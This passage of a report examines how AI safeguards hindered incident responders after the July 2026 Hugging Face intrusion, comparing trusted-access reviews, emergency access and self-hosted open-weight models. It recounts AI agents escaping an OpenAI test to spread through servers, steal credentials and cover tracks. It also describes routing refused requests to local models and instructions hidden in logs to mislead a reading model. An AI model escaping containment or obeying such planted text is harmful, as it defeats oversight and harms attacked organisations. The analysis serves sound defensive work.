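It is unclear whether enrolment would have solved the problem. Anthropic's present rules exclude its Fable models from the *Cyber Verification Program*, so if the same was true in July, approval would have helped only with Opus. Even in September, Anthropic was telling newly approved users that it would continue to block work on command-and-control infrastructure, and Hugging Face's logs were full of traces of such infrastructure. Reading those traces is different from building the infrastructure, but the team's complaint was that the safeguards had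 failed to make this kind of distinction. Early enrolment would still have improved the team's chances with little effort, and would have let it test sample logs and find any remaining blocks before an incident.

Hugging Face's official position was milder than its chief executive's posts. The company wrote in its disclosure that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other defenders to prepare a self-hosted model in advance. Kirsch and the company agree that defenders should prepare before an attack, but Kirsch favours getting a provider's approval and the company favours self-hosting. The company's second reason for self-hosting, that it avoids sending stolen credentials to an outside provider, would apply even if approval worked perfectly.

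Hugging Face has an interest in the answer because its business depends on people sharing and using open models, and its platform hosts GLM-5.2. In a comment for OpenAI's announcement, Delangue said that the incident "proves a point we've long believed" about openness and broad access to AI, so the company held this view before the incident. Its interest and prior view are reasons to want the refusal log, but hardly grounds for disbelieving its account. OpenAI, which has the opposite commercial interest, confirmed that Hugging Face's team was using open-source models when the two companies made contact. According to CNA, Anthropic did not immediately respond when reporters asked whether safeguards were hindering security work.

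The attacker's identity complicates the argument for removing safeguards. On 16 July, Hugging Face assumed that the intruder was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. In fact, the agents ran on a developer's own models, in a test for which the developer had deliberately turned protections off. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its public services would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, the incident in which safeguards obstructed a defender also shows what such models may do without them.

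Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, concluded in CNA that AI companies should keep their safeguards but stop applying the same refusals to everyone, and instead give different users controlled access to different capabilities. Trusted-access programmes already attempt this. To benefit from one on 13 July, Hugging Face would have needed approval from the right company, for the right model, covering logs full of live attack code, and someone on its team would have had to check all of this in advance.

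## How waiting times compare with the speed of intrusions

An intruder can reach a second machine within minutes, whereas Anthropic's shortest review target is two days and OpenAI publishes no target. Attack speed is measured from the intruder's entry, but a review begins only after the defender has noticed the intruder and applied for access, by which time the fastest part of the attack may be over.

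### How fast intruders move

Three companies that investigate breaches publish widely quoted figures on the timing of intrusions. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Unit 42, the incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, measures how soon data leaves the victim's network. Google's Mandiant measures both dwell time (the number of days between entry and discovery) and how quickly one criminal group hands its access to another.

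| Measure | Cases counted | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | Criminal intrusions in 2025 | Average of 29 minutes | About 48 minutes in 2024 |
| Time to data theft | More than 750 incident-response cases, October 2024 to September 2025 | 72 minutes for the fastest quarter | 285 minutes a year earlier |
| Hand-off time | The 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations in which one group passed access to another | Median of 22 seconds | More than 8 hours in 2022 |
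| Dwell time | All of Mandiant's 2025 investigations | Median of 14 days | 11 days in 2024 |

The shortest times describe a minority of attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026) gives the 72-minute figure for "the fastest attacks". KBI Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies that these were the fastest 25%, so most victims had longer. The breakout average excludes spies and can only include intruders who reached a second system. In the most extreme cases CrowdStrike reports, one intruder broke out after 27 seconds and another began taking data within four minutes.

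The 22 seconds measure how quickly one group of attackers hands access to another, not how long a victim has to react. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, which makes the hand-off almost automatic. The second group may still need hours to do its damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the pattern appeared in only 9% of investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

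Dwell time, by contrast, has lengthened, partly because spies and other patient intruders have become better at hiding. The median for espionage cases was 122 days. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of investigations and first heard of the intrusion from somebody else in the rest.

These figures come from companies that sell security services, and they cover only the incidents those companies saw. Mandiant's figures come from its consultants' investigations of targeted attacks in 2025 (Google Cloud, 2026). All three data sets end before the AI-driven attacks of summer 2026. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches, whereas CrowdStrike attributes much of the increase in breakout speed to AI. If Mandiant is right, the figures mostly describe human intruders with good tools and may understate how fast attacks are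 now.

A two-day review takes about 100 times as long as the average breakout and 40 times as long as the 72 minutes to data theft. Even a one-hour review would come too late to stop the average breakout. Only defences that are already running, such as software that automatically isolates a machine, can respond that quickly. Review time still matters because defenders can prevent some damage after they discover an intrusion, including further theft with stolen passwords, the intruder's return through a hidden back door and the encryption of servers the intruder has already reached.

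### Legal deadlines for reporting

Laws in Europe and the United States also put responders under time pressure. NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which each member state puts into national law, and DORA is the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to tell investors about serious incidents. The adopted texts set these deadlines:

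| Rules | First report | Fuller report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after the fuller report |
| DORA and its 2025 reporting standards | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | 72 hours after the first report | One month after the fuller report |
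| SEC, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | An amendment within four business days of obtaining missing information | None |

A team can usually write the first European report, NIS2's early warning, without an AI model. The report has to state, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification is harder because the team must assess the incident's severity and impact and include indicators of compromise where these are available. A company that applied to Anthropic when it discovered the intrusion and got approval two days later would have one day left for that work.

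But the words "where available" allow an incomplete answer, and the SEC likewise lets a company say what it doesn't yet know and amend the filing later. The SEC's period also starts only when the company decides that the incident is material, a decision it may not unreasonably delay. A slow review therefore makes reports less complete, but it shouldn't by itself make a company miss a deadline.

### Which work can wait two days

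Some of the most urgent steps do not require an AI model. A responder can unplug a server, disable an account or block a network address within minutes, and should not wait for anyone's approval. It is harder to know which server or account to choose.

In the first hours, models are most valuable for analysis that guides the team's choices, such as finding out which keys the intruder has stolen. A two-day wait for access is serious at this stage, because if standard safeguards block the analysis, the team has to do it by hand or use another model.

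A wait for access does less harm later in the response. Reconstructing the whole intrusion, finding the original weakness, rebuilding systems and checking that the repairs hold can take weeks, as can the final report to a European regulator. If that work lasts 30 days, a two-day wait takes up less than 7% of it, and the team can do other tasks in the meantime. In long-running espionage cases, the intruder may have been inside for four months before anyone noticed, so two more days matter less unless the intruder learns of the discovery and starts destroying evidence.

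### Adding up the delay

The delay before useful work has three parts:

delay = remaining review time + activation time + time lost to residual blocks

Remaining review time is the time left in the provider's review when the team needs the model, which is zero if the organisation already has approval. Activation covers the steps between approval and a first working request. The last part covers blocks that persist after approval. The sum of these three parts applies only to work the team cannot do with a standard account, since it can use ordinary models for everything else while it waits.

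Suppose that activation takes 15 minutes, OpenAI's upper figure for a change to reach software that uses its API. Suppose also that the team sends 20 requests, that the safeguards block 5% of them, or one on average, and that each block causes a 10-minute delay. The 5% block rate is an assumption because neither company has published a rate for approved responders. The review times are Anthropic's targets.

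| Situation | Remaining review | Activation | Residual blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled firm, access already on | 0 | 0 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Enrolled firm, access still off | 0 | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Firm that applies for Defense Access during the incident | 2 days | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | About 2 days |
| The same firm, using Mythos through a cloud provider | 2 days | About 5 business days | 10 minutes | 7 to 9 days |
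| Outside responder, enrolled for its own systems but not for client work | About 1 week | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | About 1 week |
| Outside responder with no approval at all | 2 days, then about 1 week | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | About 9 days |

For most late applicants, the review accounts for nearly all of the delay, so faster activation or fewer blocks would save them little time. A firm that wants Mythos through a cloud provider is an exception, because it waits longer for activation than for the review. For an enrolled firm, the blocks matter more. If the safeguards blocked half of its 20 requests, it would lose 100 minutes. If they kept blocking one essential file however the team phrased the request, waiting would not help.

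The totals for late applicants are closer to a best case than to an average. A request for more information could restart the wait. If the two days exclude weekends, a firm that applies at six on a Friday evening may not hear until Tuesday evening, four days later. Someone with the right role must also be available to apply. For example, any employee can start a company's application to OpenAI, but an administrator must approve and submit it.

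Anthropic's target has also changed several times. An earlier version of the support page, apparently from before October, listed a target of two business days for a decision. In October, the target was seven business days for a decision or a request for more information. By early December, Anthropic had set separate targets for each tier, with two days for Defense Access, and warned that high demand was delaying Red Team Access reviews. An incident plan that relies on a particular review time could be out of date within weeks.

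### A two-day review at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face intrusion shows what an autonomous attacker can do in two days. noze reproduces Hugging Face's daily counts of recovered actions.

| Date in July 2026 | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Escaping from OpenAI's test, building a command channel |
| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers and network |
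| 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network, using stolen credentials |
| 13 | 1,130 | Taking data out, securing continued access, covering tracks |

On 11 July the agents performed an action every 11 seconds on average. Most of these actions failed, as Fortune noted, so the raw count exaggerates the danger, but some that succeeded had large effects. At 19:53 UTC the agents gained full control of a server and began spreading copies of their tools across 11 machines. At 22:43 an old configuration error let them use a single stolen credential to gain administrator rights in several clusters. The next day they could reach 181 devices on the company's private network.

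Hugging Face estimated that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure, according to a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Their last action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, so they would have got in early on 11 July. If the company had noticed them at once and applied for a review that took exactly two days, approval would have come early on 13 July. By then the agents would have carried out almost all of the 11,569 actions of the previous two days, or about two thirds of the whole attack, leaving only the last phase.

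Hugging Face's team probably detected the intrusion and cut off the agents on 13 July. If it had applied for trusted access then, a two-day wait would have brought a decision on the afternoon of 15 July. By 16 July, the team had finished its log analysis with a self-hosted model. The wait would have used up most of the time between detection and the end of that analysis, when the team needed to know which credentials to replace. With a target of seven business days, the decision would have come on 22 July.

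The comparisons above apply later rules to the July attack. Anthropic created Defense Access in October and added the two-day target after that. It is unclear which target applied in July, because the date of the older version of the page, which lists a target of two business days, is uncertain.

Hugging Face found its intruder after about two days, compared with a median of 14 days in Mandiant's yearly statistics. The company then had far more evidence to read than a human intruder would usually leave in so short a time, so it depended more on a model that would accept the logs.

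### Approval during the attack on OpenCode

In October 2026, another company, the open-source programming tool maker OpenCode, received approval while under attack. An intruder had entered one of its older systems and obtained keys that some of its customers used to pay for AI models. According to Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026), co-founder Dax Raad said that attackers tried to enter the company's systems for 48 hours straight. His team ran defensive AI agents throughout, but the models refused to process the malicious code. The problem ended when OpenCode gained access to Daybreak Blue.

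This is more direct evidence for trusted access than the Hugging Face case, because the same team worked on the same attack before and after approval. But it is only one founder's account. Infobae does not name the models that refused or give the time of the approval, and the company hasn't published its requests. The team may also have switched models when it got access, which would make it harder to tell how much the looser safeguards contributed.

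OpenCode had applied before the attack, and the approval arrived in the middle of it "by pure coincidence", according to *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion article in Mint by the Yale law students Dagher and Xiao. If so, the wait during the attack was less than 48 hours, but the full review may have taken much longer. A company that applied only after it was first blocked might have waited until well after the attack. The case therefore supports enrolling early more than applying in an emergency.

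### What preparation removes

Organisations can already enrol with both companies before an incident, and for most of them this is the best remedy for slow reviews. About a day of paperwork can save a wait of two days or more during an incident.

An enrolled organisation still needs some time to activate its access. A contributed article by a security vendor in The Hacker News covers preparing ordinary system access for outside responders, and much of its advice also applies to AI models. It recommends creating dormant accounts with multi-factor authentication and roles already set up, so that a single action switches them on. It also suggests testing whether a team can enable such an account and use it to retrieve login records within 30 minutes. In a similar drill for a trusted-access programme, the person on duty would switch on the approved model and submit a file from an old incident.

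The file should contain real hostile code. After the July intrusion, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised teams not to assume that their response tools would work on an attacker's actual material. A harmless question about log formats would show that the account works but would not test the safeguards.

Other preparation, such as keeping logs for longer, has little to do with the AI company. The vendor's article notes that many organisations keep logs for only 14 days and recommends at least 90. Mandiant's median dwell time is also 14 days. Under the shorter policy, about half of the victims in Mandiant's data would therefore have lost the records of the intruder's arrival by the time they detected the intrusion, and faster access to a model would not have let them analyse those records.

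Preparation cannot remove every delay. The safeguards will still block some requests, and they may treat a new attack differently from the last year's malware used in a drill. A provider may also change its rules or withdraw access. Staffing can cause delays in Anthropic's two higher tiers, because an organisation may add only members of the team it named in its application. The organisation can name a large team, up to the seat limit, but it can't predict that it will need the one database engineer who understands the damaged system. An approved colleague could run the model and relay questions and answers, but this would add some delay.

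*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 16 options for policymakers, including a predefined fallback for critical security functions, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures. GAO intended the fallback for AI failures and outages, but it would also help when a model refuses a request.

### Response firms that already have approval

Many victims will never enrol, because they have no security team or don't expect to need one. If they hire a firm whose approval covers client work, they don't have to wait for the provider's review. This route is already in use, for example through OpenAI's partner programme.

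OpenAI has begun to extend the idea to public bodies through a pilot with MS-ISAC, an American organisation that provides incident-response support and threat information to thousands of public-sector organisations, including schools, hospitals and water utilities. OpenAI describes the pilot as a way to develop a model that could later benefit the wider membership, so a school district cannot yet count on it. Alongside the pilot, OpenAI's partners announced more than 35 products and services that use its technology.

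The victim still has to reach the firm, sign a contract and give the firm's staff access to the affected systems. A retainer, a contract agreed in advance, removes some of that work. According to the vendor's article, a retainer only guarantees that someone will answer the phone, and firms often lose their first hours waiting for accounts and legal permission.

The capacity of approved firms may be the more serious limit. Dagher and Xiao report that one gang, SafePay, had locked up the systems of at least 600 businesses and infrastructure operators, and that OpenAI had found two flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. If attackers exploited such flaws on a large scale, many victims would call the same approved firms in the same week.

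### Emergency access with review afterwards

Emergency access would give a victim a model with looser safeguards before a full review instead of after it. No provider publishes such a scheme. Dagher and Xiao propose one for the United States, modelled on the 911 emergency number. A person or organisation under attack would call and receive monitored access to leading models without guardrails for a limited time, such as 72 hours.

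The article proposes that the government help verify callers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has warned organisations of attacks more than 4,300 times since late 2022, often before the victims had noticed. Almost 7,800 critical-infrastructure organisations already use its free vulnerability scanning, so it knows who they are. As a precedent, the article cites a federal programme that gives priority to important telecommunications services.

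One advantage of 72 hours is that an ordinary review, which Anthropic aims to finish in two days, could be completed before the emergency access expired. The victim could then continue under normal approval. If checking a caller's identity took an hour, the delay calculated above would fall from two days to about an hour and a half.

Attackers could call too. The simplest fraud would be to invent a company or pose as a real one, and send fake logs, which a language model could write convincingly. A provider could catch much of this fraud by checking business registers and calling the organisation on a number it had found independently.

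A more careful attacker could register a real company, rent a few servers and infect them. The logs and malware would then be genuine, so examining them would not expose the trick. Checking the organisation's history would work better. A hospital that CISA has scanned for three years is hard to fake, but a company founded last month should probably go through the ordinary review.

The hardest case is an intruder who has already broken into a real organisation and asks for help in its name. The intruder may control its email, know its systems and hold authentic evidence of the attack. Proof of control over the company's website or servers would be worthless, because the intruder controls them too. A phone call to a contact the organisation registered before the incident would be a much stronger check, especially if that contact also had to use a hardware key kept away from the office network.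 The Hacker News article recommends separate communication channels for a related reason, which is that intruders may be reading the victim's messages.

Dagher and Xiao point out that lying to a US government agency is a federal crime. That may deter a dishonest American company, but it would do little to deter a criminal in a country that doesn't extradite suspects. Confirmation from somebody with independent knowledge would help more. CISA could confirm that it had sent a warning, or an established response firm could confirm that it was working on the case. In the EU, a victim covered by NIS2 already has to send an authority an early warning within 24 hours, and that authority could vouch for the victim if the law allowed it and it had enough staff.

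Limiting the access itself would reduce the harm from callers who pass these checks. Removing all guardrails, as the article proposes, goes well beyond what most victims need in the first three days. A provider could allow log analysis, malware analysis and help with removal, while still blocking new exploits and attacks on outside systems. It could also restrict access to one or two named people, cap the number of requests, retain all data and have staff watch the session.

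The scope of emergency access matters because a later review can close an account but cannot take back what the model has produced. Giving an impostor an explanation of a malicious script usually does little harm, but a working exploit for an unpatched product could do damage for months. Emergency access is therefore easiest to defend for roughly the work covered by Anthropic's Defense Access, and much harder for the work covered by Red Team Access.

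With these checks, the scheme would serve fewer people than a telephone line open to everyone. It would work best for organisations that had already registered a contact or were known to an agency. A small business unknown to both the scheme and the agency would still face a longer check. But registering a contact takes far less effort than a full application, and a body such as CISA could register contacts for thousands of organisations when they sign up for its scanning service.

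## Running an open-weight model on one's own infrastructure

An organisation that already has an open-weight model working on its own machines doesn't have to apply for access or convince anyone that it is under attack. No outside company can filter its requests, change the model or withdraw access. The organisation must also do the work a provider would otherwise do, from finding hardware to checking how staff use the model.

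The evidence, including any secrets in it, also stays in-house, whereas neither vetted programme exempts users from data retention by default. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia says privacy is probably one of the biggest reasons to run a model locally, and also cites lower costs for large volumes of data and freedom from providers' rate limits. DeGrazia teaches a SANS course on using local models in forensics and so has a stake in the subject, but also advises analysts to use commercial tools where those work better.

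Keeping evidence in-house protects it only if the intruder can't reach the model. A model server on the compromised network could give the intruder a well-organised copy of the responders' findings. The team may also have to shut down that part of the network to contain the attack, which would take the model offline. A separate network with its own logins avoids both problems, but it has to be in place before the incident.

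### Refusals that remain

Downloading a model removes the provider's classifiers, but not the refusals its developer trained into it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested these refusals in GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used in July. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused none of 10 tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step but stated no such purpose.

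Responders' requests rarely state a malicious purpose, so most should be answered. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused security tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, which responders need for analysing malware. The testers got answers by retrying a few times.

A refusal of this kind disrupts a responder's work less than a block on a hosted model, because nobody will suspend the account for repeating the request. The team can also test the exact version it will use in an emergency, and no provider can later add a filter that makes the model refuse a malware sample it accepted in testing.

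### How far open-weight models trail in attack tests

Most published comparisons measure how well models attack systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and hosted models on 70 short tasks that included reverse engineering, cryptography and exploiting websites. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

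AISI also used a longer test, The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the best hosted models. The table combines CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 with those in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

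| Test | Open-weight models | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | GLM-5.2: 11; Kimi K3: 17 | Most capable US models: 28.5 |
| Exploits that could run any code, for 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | Kimi K3: 0 | Most capable US models: 20 on average |
| Difficult hacking puzzles solved | GLM-5.2: 39% | Opus 4.8: 48%; Mythos Preview: 66%; GPT-5.5: 71% |

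The testers had turned off the hosted models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. Where those safeguards block an ordinary customer's work, the customer would get less from the hosted models, so the practical gap is narrower than the table shows.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. By Z.ai's own figures, its score on the Chrome test rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and it was slightly better at finding software flaws than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models.

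*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest advance by hosted models. Both models broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI has not published results for open-weight models on that network. The test also covered only attack, with no human defenders present, so it gives little indication of how well hosted or open-weight models would read a victim's logs.

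### The gap in forensic work

Trials on malware and investigations are fewer and smaller. LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* reports two with Kimi K3. Sergei, of the malware-research group Open Analysis Labs, used it to reverse-engineer a malicious program and found that it worked as well as he had once expected Claude Opus to work by 2026. Anna Pham, of the security company Huntress, gave K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same task. Claude was faster, but K3 needed fewer than half as many actions and found a technical marker that Claude missed.

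These are good results for K3, but each comes from one person's trial, and Sonnet 4.6 was neither Anthropic's newest nor its strongest model. Moonshot had probably not yet released K3's parameters, in which case the testers used a hosted version. The trials tested the model's skill, not how well it would run on a victim's own hardware.

In a test by the software company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security-investigation tasks and Claude Opus solved 35, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. With so few tasks, chance alone could explain a difference of seven.

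SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, found a much larger gap on a harder task. Its study, reprinted in Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, tested the models on fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 whose real purpose is easy to miss. The models had to reverse-engineer it, identify the engineering software it targeted, and revise their conclusions as new evidence arrived in eight stages. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages in each of three runs. GLM-5.2, in a single run with a $100 budget, made what the researchers called a decent attempt at the first stage. It lost 113 functions from its working file during the run and had to restore them from a backup.

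One run can't establish GLM-5.2's capabilities, but the hosted GPT-5.5 also never got past the first stage, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 went further without finishing. On this evidence, GLM-5.2 was close to hosted models from a few months earlier and far behind the newest one. The security company Irregular saw a similar pattern in its attack tests. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was strong at reverse engineering but solved none of the long scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 substantially more reliable over long tasks.

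Most responders don't need a model to finish a long investigation on its own. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, SentinelLABS had used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as assistants on the same malware. With their help, a less experienced analyst did three weeks of expert work in eight to ten hours. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, so it could plausibly give similar help. The gap between open-weight and hosted models looks small enough for explaining a script or sorting log entries that an open-weight model is more useful than a better hosted model that blocks the request. A team without access to a leading hosted model may still be at a large disadvantage with unusual malware that takes days to understand.

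### A worked cost example

This section uses GLM-5.3 as its example because Z.ai has not released the parameters of its newer flagship, GLM-5.4. The model has about 753 billion parameters, which take up 1,508 GB at their original 16-bit precision (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Storing each parameter less precisely saves memory but lowers quality somewhat. An 8-bit version takes 801 GB and a 4-bit version 467 GB. The smallest version takes 217 GB, but its quality is markedly lower.

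CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results with an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, which gives some reassurance about that version. The 4-bit version is riskier, and a team should test it on evidence from past incidents before relying on it.

Suppose a log has 17,000 events, about as many as Hugging Face's, and each event takes up 500 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), for a total of 8.5 million. If the model writes a 50-token note on each event, it writes 850,000 tokens. The table compares a desktop computer with a rented server that has eight Nvidia H200 GPUs (the chips that run most AI models), each with 141 GB of memory.

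| | Mac Studio | Rented server |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GLM-5.3 | 4-bit, 467 GB | 8-bit, 801 GB |
| Available memory | 512 GB | 1,128 GB |
| Price | Just over €10,000 to buy | $32 an hour, assuming $4 per GPU |
| Reading speed (assumed) | 150 tokens a second | 10,000 tokens a second |
| Writing speed (assumed) | 15 tokens a second | 103 tokens a second |
| Time to read the log | 15.7 hours | 14 minutes |
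| Time to write the notes | 15.7 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Total | About 31 hours | About 2.5 hours |

The Mac's price comes from Cornelißen, and GLM-5.2's output speed of 103 tokens a second comes from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The other speeds and the rental price are illustrative assumptions, which a team should replace with its own measurements and quotes. The server could also work on many events at once, and handling ten at a time would cut the writing time to about 14 minutes if each kept its full speed.

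Other factors would make the work slower. Models often reason at length before answering, which could multiply the amount of text they generate several times. They also reread the same evidence repeatedly during an investigation. SentinelLABS's single run with GLM-5.2 used 267 million tokens, nearly 30 times as many as this example. Across all its experiments, however, most of the tokens were material the models had already processed, which takes less computation to reread.

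On these assumptions, one pass through the log costs about $80 in server rent, which is trivial during a breach. Keeping the server ready all month would cost about $23,000. The Mac is a one-time purchase at less than half that price, but it has little memory to spare for long stretches of log. If it were already set up, it would still finish the log in under two days, which is Anthropic's target for reviewing an application.

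A smaller model may suit most teams better. News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) describes GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them for each token. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion, so the smaller model should run about twice as fast. At the same compression as the 4-bit version above, it would need about 200 GB and should fit comfortably on the Mac.

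At the other extreme, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would need 1,400 GB of memory, more than the whole rented server has. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot also attached a restrictive licence to the parameters, which a company's lawyers would want to read before an incident.

GLM-5.3-Flash would process the example log for less than a dollar on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. But using OpenRouter means sending the evidence to another company, so a victim that pays more to run the model on its own infrastructure is mostly buying privacy and guaranteed availability.

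### Four ways to arrange it

Cisco Talos compares four ways for security teams to avoid a provider's safeguards, only one of which requires the team to own or manage all of the hardware.

| Option | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Private infrastructure | The organisation runs the model on its own GPUs or in a dedicated private cloud | Buying GPUs can take months, and running them takes money and specialists |
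| Rented capacity | A company such as Baseten or Together AI runs the customer's chosen model without adding its own refusals | Dedicated machines are often in short supply, and shared ones may bring back the filters and the privacy concerns |
| Automatic fallback | Software sends any request that a hosted model refuses to a smaller model the organisation controls | The two models may interpret a request differently, and the team may have to maintain both |
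| Shared industry model | Organisations in one sector pay for and govern a model together | Members must agree on the rules, and all of them may need it at once |

Private infrastructure gives the most control and makes most sense for an organisation that can use the hardware every day. The financial company Revolut had 2,000 engineers writing code with GLM-5.3 on its own servers, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. In an emergency, such a company could give some of its server capacity to the security team.

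Renting avoids the purchase but weakens the confidentiality argument, because the evidence is then on another company's machines, even if a contract forbids that company to look at it. The licence for GLM-5.3 may also limit the rental options. Companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a safety review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Amazon and Microsoft, whose platforms Cisco Talos lists among the rental options, are both far above that threshold.

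### How a fallback would work

Automatic fallback is probably best for a team that is usually satisfied with its hosted model. The team sends every request through a gateway, a program that checks each answer before passing it on. If the hosted model refuses, the gateway sends the request to the local model, and the analyst may hardly notice. Automated agents would also be less likely to skip a step because of a refusal.

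The gateway first has to recognise a refusal. A classifier block often comes with an error message or notice that software can easily detect, but a refusal by the model is ordinary text. Searching for typical refusal phrases, as Campbell and colleagues did, misclassifies many answers. Partial answers are even harder to detect because they contain no outright refusal.

The local model also needs the information the hosted model already had. If the hosted model refuses the fifteenth message, the gateway has to pass on the previous 14 along with any files, and a smaller model may not be able to handle that much text. The team could reduce this problem by having the hosted model keep a short running summary of the investigation.

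A fallback doesn't protect confidential evidence either, because the hosted model's provider receives each request before refusing it. Repeatedly sending malware to a provider that forbids it might also put the company's account at risk. A safer design would sort requests before sending them. Anything that contained suspected malware, stolen passwords or customers' records would go to the local model, and the hosted model would handle the rest, such as drafting reports or explaining a vendor's documentation. The sorting software would make mistakes, but the team could set it to keep uncertain cases in-house.

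### Sharing a model within an industry

Many US sectors already have organisations that share threat information. Cisco Talos suggests that these organisations could also share a model, perhaps adapted to the attacks their members see most often. It calls this its most speculative option, but it may be the only form of self-hosting that a water utility with two IT staff could manage.

The members would need rules about who may use the model and for what, and about who can read whose evidence. Competitors may not want their breach records on the same machine. Separate encrypted storage for each member would help, but all the members would still have to trust the machine's administrators.

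Capacity would be hardest to share during an attack on the whole sector. If 100 members each submitted a log of 17,000 events to the rented server in the example, and it processed ten requests at a time at full speed, the last member would wait about two days, as long as Anthropic's target for a review. The group could reserve extra rented capacity, limit each member's share or put hospitals first, but it would have to decide this before members were competing for the same server.

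### Risks and possible answers

A hosted provider can record what its users do and look for misuse. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that such records had discouraged attackers from using the best models, because anyone who later examined the records could learn the attackers' methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk because attackers can run it on their own infrastructure. AISI notes that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it.

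That is a serious argument against releasing very capable models openly, but a weaker one against defenders using a model that is already public. If a hospital declines to run GLM-5.3, attackers can still download it. However, a hospital employee could use the model to plan a theft without any provider noticing. To reduce that risk, the hospital can log every request, restrict access to named people and have someone outside the security team review the logs.

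A second danger is that an intruder who expects a model to read the logs can hide instructions in the evidence, such as a file name or line of code that tells the model to ignore a certain account. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known attacks of this general kind, using instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American hosted ones.

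CAISI did not test security logs, which may contain far more hostile text than an office inbox. Responders can limit the damage from such text by keeping the model that reads evidence offline, as SentinelLABS did during the fast16 tests, and giving it no power to change anything. A person or a second program can then check the containment steps before carrying them out. Hosted models need the same precautions, though their providers may supply some.

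Some organisations will distrust the strongest open-weight models discussed here because they are Chinese, and nobody can rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting 753 billion weights. A model cut off from the internet can't send evidence to its developer, but it could still overlook particular traces or give bad advice. Organisations could catch some of these errors by comparing its findings with those of another developer's model, or by having a person check the important conclusions against the original logs. Those whose rules exclude Chinese software could choose an American open-weight model such as Nvidia's Nemotron, but would have to test its forensic skill themselves.

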